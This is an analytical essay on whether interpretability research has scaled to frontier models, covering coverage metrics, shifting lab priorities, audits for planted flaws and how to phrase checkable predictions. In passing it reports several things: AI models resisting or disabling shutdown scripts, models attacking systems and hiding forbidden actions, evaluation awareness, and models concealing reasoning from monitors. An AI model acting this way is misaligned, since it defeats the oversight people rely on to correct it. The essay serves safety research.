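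They then agreed on a test. A researcher would replace a head with a few lines of code that only continue repeated patterns, and measure how much this reduces the damage done by replacing the head's output with its average. One participant guessed 10 to 20%, and another said that earlier experiments supported the guess. Heads that continue patterns do turn up in model after model, but most of what such a head contributes may be something else. The believer was right that researchers had found a recognisable structure, though the skeptic was also right to question how much of even a single component it explained.

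The two sides still disagreed about how much coverage is enough. The skeptical side wanted around 99% for a large model, because an explanation can score a high percentage and still miss much of the model's ability, as happens with the loss recovered metric. One participant estimated that an explanation capturing 98% of GPT-4's advantage over a crude model that looks at most at the previous word would only reach the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that scores 90% could therefore cover only abilities that nobody worries about.

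One participant found this compelling but still resisted the conclusion. GPT-4's advantage might come from a few crucial places where it gets something right and GPT-3.5 does not, and researchers could explain those without explaining everything else. Part of the missing performance might also be an artefact of the test, because deleting components disturbs the rest of the network.

A percentage can't settle this because it doesn't show which abilities an explanation covers. One participant proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would add an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then test the small model on a task where it normally does far worse than the large one. If the small model got 80% of the way to the large model's performance, the explanation would have captured something that matters.

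Amodei and Hendrycks are also partly addressing different questions. Amodei was right that researchers could identify millions of concepts in a commercial model and trace some of its reasoning, which they could not do a year earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott were also right that little practical benefit had followed. For example, Google DeepMind's autoencoders had just done worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.

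The two sides are closer on the goal than their papers' titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study models from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, which uses these patterns to detect or change a property such as honesty. They point out that a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. A checkup built from probes could therefore satisfy both sides.

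Even if both sides accept that goal, they disagree about whether detailed knowledge of mechanisms would make the checkup more reliable. Amodei thinks every advance adds to researchers' ability to diagnose problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the effort would do more good elsewhere. Auditing experiments can test this, and so far the results for sparse autoencoders mostly support Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. Natural language autoencoders have done better, at least for auditors with no training data to search.

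### Whether passing one test means passing another

Running a method on a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient for explaining most of the model, as the researchers who scaled autoencoders say themselves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues look back on their work at Google DeepMind. They say the method cleared a basic hurdle because "nothing broke when scaling it to frontier models". But they could not tell what an improvement in reconstruction error meant for what autoencoders can do, or how low the error would have to be.

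Some researchers think the field should seek coverage before size. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao, first author of the study of GPT-4's autoencoders, makes this case. Gao's team at OpenAI trains small models from scratch so that few of their internal connections are active, which makes their circuits easier to read. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and did not cover the MLP blocks. The new models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity.

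Gao concedes that the comparison somewhat favors the new method, because these models were designed to be readable and the earlier one was not. Gao also accepts that the method itself cannot scale to frontier models. The hope is that fully understanding a model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, would help researchers learn how to understand one like GPT-2. Researchers following this plan can be on course even if they fail the test of size for years.

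High coverage would not guarantee that the results are useful, either. Amodei imagines knowing every concept and circuit in a model and asks "So what?" Someone would still have to work out which of the millions of circuits matter for a decision.

Findings can be useful with almost no coverage of the model, which is the main weakness in the skeptical opening of the 2023 debate. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most effective directions came from the difference between a single pair of prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that years of work toward near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result. Likewise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples without explaining most of the model.

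However, Nanda and colleagues do not classify the Sonnet 4.5 work as interpretability. They define mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to explain its behaviour, and the researchers used internals mainly to control it. So although the work is one of the best examples of use without coverage, it shows that working with internals can be useful and is weaker evidence that understanding them is useful.

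### Finding a danger and ruling one out

One convincing case is enough to show that a model has a dangerous property, but showing that it has none seems to require looking everywhere. This is the strongest reason to care about coverage, and people on both sides of the 2023 debate accepted it. Even the participant who resisted the 99% bar thought that listing every feature to rule out a deceptive one would require something like 99.9%.

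But a convincing case takes more work than finding a suspicious feature. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

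The researchers had to understand one episode to tell malice from confusion, and they did not need to examine the model's internals to do so. They might need to in harder cases, such as a model putting a security hole in code used to monitor AI systems. Nanda argues that nobody will respond properly to such an incident without a rigorous account of what happened and why. That account could still leave most of the model unexplained.

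Proving that a danger is absent is a different matter, but a decision rarely needs proof. Suppose the prior probability that a model has some dangerous property is $p$, and a search would find the property with probability $s$ if it were there. If the search raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-p\,s}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a search that can detect half of such problems lowers the probability to 5.3% when it finds nothing. One that can detect 90% lowers it to 1.1%, and one that can detect 99% lowers it to 0.1%. So an imperfect search provides useful evidence, and a developer can combine it with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

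But $s$ is the chance of finding this danger, and average coverage predicts it poorly. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a hidden plan could be rare. If a method described 90% of a model's activity but had only a 5% chance of finding the plan, finding nothing would lower the probability that a plan exists from 10% to about 9.5%.

Researchers can estimate $s$ by planting known flaws and counting how many an auditor finds. The estimate is reliable only if the planted flaws resemble natural ones and the model doesn't work against the search. A commenter on Gao's essay raised the extreme possibility that a capable AI could encrypt its thoughts, in which case finding no flaws would not be evidence that there are none. Another commenter described a slower version of the problem, in which developers who optimise a model against a warning signal also encourage it to hide what the signal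 detects. That commenter thought deeper understanding might be more robust, because developers could then correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal.

Someone might accept less than full coverage, as long as a person could answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. Nobody would then have to hold a whole explanation in mind, which answers part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that a perfect answer still has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would overturn it. The reader had once hoped for good but imperfect arguments, but became less optimistic because simple tests work poorly on models. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, and some attention heads work against the answer that other heads promote.

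A more promising reply is that researchers could limit what the unexplained part can do. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or bound its effects. Researchers would not have to explain the tail if they could show that it is too weak to produce a certain danger.

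Hendrycks and Hiscott think danger often lies in the tail, and this disagreement does not depend on how anyone defines scaling. Whether they are right probably depends on the kind of danger. A model that pursues a secret plan over several days has to keep track of it, which should involve some fairly prominent structure. A model trained to misbehave when it sees one rare phrase might show no sign of this until the phrase appears, and the components responsible could be small.

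### Whether skeptics moved the goalposts

The case against the skeptics is that people first doubted whether autoencoders would work on large models, then complained, once Anthropic had shown that they did, that nobody had compared them with simpler methods. One reader defended Anthropic on this ground, arguing that the method might have done worse on larger models and that outside researchers could not have run the experiment.

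Hendrycks and Hiscott give some further support to the charge. They complain that much of the work concerns small models, then count Google DeepMind's study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla against the field because it took months and only partly explained the behaviour. Each complaint is reasonable, but together they mean that a study counts as a success only if it examines a large model, explains enough of the behaviour and takes a reasonable amount of time. They also credit representation engineering with making models more honest and harder to attack. That method also uses models' internals, but they present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, so its successes do not improve that field's record.

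The best evidence for the defence is that several critics stated their standards early. In the 2023 debate, critics were already asking for practical results and comparisons. In a comment on DeepMind's essay, Hendrycks, evidently the commenter, says he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he was already skeptical.

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next autoencoder paper, which appeared sixteen days later. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that the paper fulfilled the first three, including proofs of concept for a useful kind of task, but not the other seven. One of those seven was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as competing methods could.

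Casper called this an underperformance, and the scoring rule shows by how much. If he had given an outcome a probability of $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ points for achieving it and lost $p$ points for failing to. Adding these up gives the number of outcomes achieved minus the number he expected:

$$\text{score} = 3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

He expected about 3.7 of the ten predictions to come true and judged that three had. The shortfall is small, and he chose and judged the predictions himself. The three that came true were the only ones he had thought more likely than not, so the paper was close to what he expected. But the predictions do show that he wanted a comparison with other methods before he knew the result, so he, at least, did not change his standard afterward.

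### Whether proponents lowered them

Casper accused Anthropic of using "Motte and Bailey" claims, which means benefiting from a bold claim but defending only a modest one when somebody objects. One of his examples was that autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". A specialist reads this as a result about applying autoencoders to large models, but a politician might think it means that large models are now interpretable.

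A form of the misunderstanding Casper feared had already occurred. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems being black boxes, and sent a similar letter to President Biden. Two people associated with the Biden letter later admitted that the claim was false. The 2024 paper can't fairly be blamed for this, because Casper was already citing one such claim on the day the paper came out.

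Several readers blamed the firm rather than Anthropic, whose researchers had said publicly that much remained to be done. Casper called the readers' points basically fair but still thought unqualified claims had contributed to the misconception. He seems right, because although Anthropic listed the limits of its method, people who repeat a headline usually leave them out.

The other evidence for lowered standards is that proponents now aim for less than they used to. Nanda and colleagues worked for years towards understanding networks completely, but now write that partial understanding "sufficed" for the Sonnet 4.5 work. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are just giving up, and admit that in a strictly technical sense they are.

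Researchers can openly change their goal without misleading anyone, but it is misleading to present a result under the new standard as progress towards the old one. DeepMind's new scope makes this a real risk because it includes any work that uses a model's internals and any work that explains its behaviour, even by reading its answers. The Gemini shutdown study falls within that scope, although the researchers never examined the model's activations. It was a good investigation, but it is not evidence that methods for reading internals have scaled.

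### Why Google DeepMind changed its aim

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and felt they learned little in the first half of the year. They were reducing reconstruction error without knowing whether this brought them closer to anything useful. They learned more once they tested the method on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

The team now starts from a goal for making artificial general intelligence safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a task it can measure today, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model, and tries the simplest methods first. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to check within about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

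A measurable task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Their doubts about complete understanding are partly technical. Autoencoders leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is far more computation to explain than in the choice of one word. Models designed to be interpretable remain too expensive to train at frontier size. Introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarized the conclusion more bluntly, saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

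Nanda and colleagues also want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. They propose judging ambitious research by its results on practical tasks instead of by reconstruction error. This would replace the test of coverage with something close to the test of use.

Leo Gao objects that coverage also gives researchers good feedback. They can measure how much worse a model performs when they replace activations with what an explanation predicts, or delete everything outside a circuit. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so there is still plenty of room to improve on them. Gao compares understanding a model to using a proper debugger, and other methods to guessing at settings until broken software works again. Fixes made by guessing can fail without warning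 when the software changes, and future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones.

That is a good argument for keeping some people on the ambitious project. It would be stronger if Gao could show that understanding small, specially trained models carries over to large ordinary ones. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches, and credits the pragmatic one with staying close to actual behaviour and data. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, rejects such compromises and tells researchers to choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric.

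Another critic, in the comments on DeepMind's essay, thought asking about impact in advance steers people away from the most important discoveries. The critic's example was Newton, who could not have predicted what mechanics would be used for. Nanda and colleagues admit this might be true and say members of their own team disagree about it. They reply that most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good by being practical.

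### Why Anthropic followed a year later

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

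This departed less from Jack Lindsey's work than from the team's original programme. Lindsey had led the evaluation-awareness work on Sonnet 4.5, which DeepMind's researchers held up as an example to follow. But Lindsey was wary of letting measurable tasks direct research. According to Nanda and colleagues, the Sonnet project began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and the useful measurement came afterwards.

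DeepMind's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey gives the expected decline of that method as a reason for change. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind was describing models from 2025, so the two views are compatible. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even if their coverage stays the same.

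The pressure grew after recent incidents in which models attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what reasoning had led to these actions.

### Whether coverage has become unnecessary

DeepMind's team has conceded that it will not pursue full coverage itself, but it does not claim that nobody can achieve it, and it describes ambitious work as one bet among several. Anthropic's change looks more like a postponement, because the need to investigate incidents and replace weakening monitors would be urgent even if full decomposition were certain to succeed in ten years. Opinion about the prospects for full decomposition has not moved in one direction either. Two months before the announcement, Cammarata argued that the outlook for understanding networks was much better than the field had feared.

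Nanda and colleagues make the stronger claim that near-complete understanding is not needed for AGI to go well. The record supports them on finding and fixing problems, since every known case in which interpretability changed how a developer trained or monitored a model involved low coverage. To rule problems out, they rely on something other than interpretability. Nanda calls the hope of being able to "say for sure there's no deception" a narrow reason for doing interpretability, and says the field will not solve safety by itself.

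That is reasonable while the argument depends on models' limited capabilities, as it did in METR's review. Once it can't depend on them, interpretability could help rule out a danger through near-complete coverage, or through a search with a known, high chance of finding it. No one has yet shown that either is possible for a frontier model, but the search has the advantage that researchers can start measuring its chance of success now.

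## Writing a claim about scaling that can be checked

A claim about scaling is checkable if two judges, working separately from the same evidence, would score it the same way. "Interpretability has scaled" is hard to check because it is unclear what would make it false. "Interpretability will never scale" has the same problem, and it can also never be confirmed because it has no end date.

Prediction markets, where people bet on questions that somebody later has to settle, show how hard it is to write a checkable claim. Under the rules of Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, the answer is 100% if the research community "widely agrees" that it fully understands the model, which nobody can look up. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…* sets a deadline for testing the skeptical view that nobody will find, inside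 a language model, a kind of thinking that was unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky settles it by personal judgment. When a trader asked what behaviour might count, he suggested "Being able to talk like a person", and the trader had to ask for something narrower.

Judges can agree on a result that doesn't measure what the claim is about. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, the share of problems that a public table listed as having existing work. Any two judges could count the entries and agree, but a problem with existing work may still be far from solved.

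### What to fix in advance

1. **Date and model.** Choose the model by a rule, such as the highest score on a named index on a named day. The rule should say whether unreleased models count. Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* includes models that a lab uses internally for real work, but not those it is only testing.
2. **Part of the model.** State which layers and components the researchers must examine, and on what kind of text.
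3. **Measure and threshold.** Write both down before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of models with up to 70 million parameters, did this, and argues that a claim which then fails "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".
4. **Baseline.** Name the simpler method and give it the same time and budget. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger suggests prompting and fine-tuning as baselines for steering.
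5. **Decision.** Name the release, training run or monitor that the finding should affect, and what the developer would otherwise do. If the claim isn't about decisions, say so.
6. **Judge.** Name who scores the claim and what they can see. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes putting claims into a common format that software can read and rescore. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks research by its code as well as its written report, and applies it to 30 pieces of work by people and AI agents.

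A skeptic can use the same list to turn "interpretability will never scale" into "nobody will have passed this test by this date". Both sides are then predicting the result of the same test.

Before two people commit to a claim, they should each score a few invented outcomes, such as a method that passes the threshold but on a slightly older model. If their scores differ, the wording needs more work. Precise wording also has a drawback, because someone can foresee events correctly and still lose on a technicality. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* notes that bettors have coined a word for such a person.

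### Five dimensions for choosing a measure

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions. They don't connect these to meanings of scaling, but each suits one meaning best:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure | Meaning it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components that a method calls important really affect the behaviour? | Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Application at size |
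| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starting values, or between paraphrased prompts | Application at size |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect | Coverage |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance with the components removed, or with only them active | Coverage |
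| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Improvement in people's ability to predict or fix the model | Use in decisions |

The exact formula matters when someone sets a threshold. For a set of components $S$, let $M$ be the model's average score on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full model})}$$

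Suppose the behaviour is answering yes-or-no questions, and the full model gets 90% right. A set of components that does nothing useful would still get about 50% right by guessing, so its sufficiency would be about 56% (50/90). Removing every component that matters would also leave the model guessing, so the necessity of those components would be only about 44% (40/90). Guessing alone would therefore satisfy a claim that some circuit is "at least 55% sufficient". Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of an equal number of random components, which would reveal the problem.

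They also define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. Researchers could raise this number by leaving out controls that the intervention damages, so the claim has to list the controls too.

Of the five dimensions, human interpretability is the closest to use in decisions, because its measures compare people who have the explanation with people who don't. But none of the five covers whether a developer acted on a finding, so a claim about use also needs evidence from the record of decisions.

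Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources in large studies. Researchers making a claim about a frontier model may therefore have to rely on two or three dimensions, which they should name beforehand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Researchers making claims about autoencoder features should therefore specify how many training runs have to agree.

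### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a goal and not a forecast, so missing it would not refute his separate bet on the next 5 to 10 years. Nearly every word leaves something open:

| Words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "Interpretability" | Whether probes count, and whether auditors may also talk to the model |
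| "Reliably" | How often an audit must find the same problem, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
| "Detect" | Whether a warning is enough, or the auditor must say what is wrong |
| "Most" | The total that the detected problems are a share of |
| "Model problems" | Which faults count, and how serious they must be |
| "By 2027" | Whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year |

"Reliably" and "most" are separate requirements. Imagine a model with ten problems. One tool finds the same six in every audit, while another has a 60% chance of finding each of the ten. Both find six on average, but only the tool that repeats its findings reliably detects most of the problems. If "reliably" means in at least four audits out of five, the other tool's chance of passing for any given problem is

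$$5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.34$$

"Model problems" is the hardest term to pin down. Amodei's ideal checkup covers lying, power-seeking, flaws that jailbreaks exploit, the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". Anthropic later defined misalignment in its August 2026 risk report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the definition depends on what a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would object to, perhaps with the help of interpretability tools that don't exist yet. That may be sensible, but nobody can use it to count a model's problems until those tools work. Counting known problems doesn't work either, because audits miss some, as Anthropic's did before the break-ins. Flaws planted by outsiders are less realistic, but their number is known.

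The three versions below take the later deadline. They all concern the public Anthropic model that scores highest on a named index on 1 July 2027, which leaves six months for the work. A version for **application at size** could read:

> By 31 December 2027, Anthropic will have trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the model. An outside evaluator will pick 200 active features at random. Judges who see only a feature's label will distinguish passages that activate the feature from other passages on similar subjects with at least 80% accuracy. They will score below 60% on features from an untrained copy of the model. This claim is not about any decision.

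Anthropic could pass this test without detecting a single problem. A version for **coverage** has to say what the method should cover, and the natural choice here is the computation behind misconduct:

> By 31 December 2027, an outside evaluator will randomly draw 200 episodes of misconduct from a log that Anthropic closed on 1 October. For each episode, Anthropic will name at most 1% of the model's neurons, from any layer. Setting those neurons to their average values will stop the misconduct in more than 100 episodes and lower the model's score on a named coding test by less than two points. Doing the same to random sets of neurons of equal size will stop it in fewer than 20 episodes. This claim does not cover any decision.

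This tests necessity, a limited form of specificity, and the share of cases in which the components matter. It says nothing about the rest of what the model computes. A version for **use in decisions** is closest to what Amodei seems to have meant:

> By 31 December 2027, outsiders will have planted one flaw in each of 50 copies of the model. Each copy will be audited five times, with one answer allowed per audit. Auditors who can read activations at any layer will name the flaw in at least four of the five audits for at least 33 copies, and will report a flaw in at most 5 of 50 control copies. Under the same rules and with the same budget, a team that can talk to the model and search its training data but not read its activations will find at least 10 fewer flaws. During 2027, Anthropic will have delayed, retrained or restricted at least one model, or added a monitor to it, because of such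 an audit. An evaluator with access to the company's records will publish the scores and confirm that behavioural tests had not already prompted the change.

The threshold is 33 of 50, rather than a bare majority of 26, to allow for luck. Auditors who could find half of all such flaws would reach 33 less than 2% of the time. They are limited to one answer because a list of ten guesses can contain the right one by chance. The other numbers are debatable, and a skeptic may want higher ones, but they have to be settled before the audit.

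The claim should also require that Anthropic has not trained the model against the auditors' tools. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set, which loses its value if developers train on it, and warns that even using the results to adjust training gradually leaks information.

### How badly worded claims fail

**A company's best model can change before a prediction's deadline.** Suppose someone had predicted early in 2026 that a new method for reading activations would work on Anthropic's best model by July. The Jacobian lens appeared that month, but with results only on models older than the company's newest. One judge would accept those results as close enough, and another would not. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, warns that applying interpretability to new frontier models may take until after their initial release dates.

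**Someone chooses the measure after the result.** In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for 1 October of continuing to develop its alignment assessments, aiming to use interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It did not say how it would measure that signal. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal in that form and reported that evidence from interpretability is "featured in all recent system cards". A generous judge could call that success even if the evidence added nothing to the behavioural tests.

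Another goal from the same February list was easier to score because it named a baseline. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The resulting system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. The goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparisons covered only biological ones, so a strict judge might have hesitated to say it was met.

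**The evidence is private.** Someone inside Anthropic might be able to check a claim that interpretability led the company to fix problems in the training of Claude Mythos Preview at least five times, but outsiders have only the word "sometimes" in a system card. An evaluator with access can settle the matter only if its terms let it report the answer. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and if it had done so, the public might never have learned of the review. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on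 how governments can support deeper access for evaluators.

**Readers take success on chosen examples as a success rate.** The auditing exercise that Amodei cites involved a single planted flaw, so it shows that people could find that flaw, but not what share of flaws they would find. Even five successes on five randomly chosen flaws would be modest evidence that a tool finds "most" flaws, since a tool that finds 55% of them would find all five about one time in twenty. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often shows carefully selected examples without failures or coverage statistics. Successes give a rate only if someone other than the researchers draws the sample and the count includes every case in which the method found nothing.
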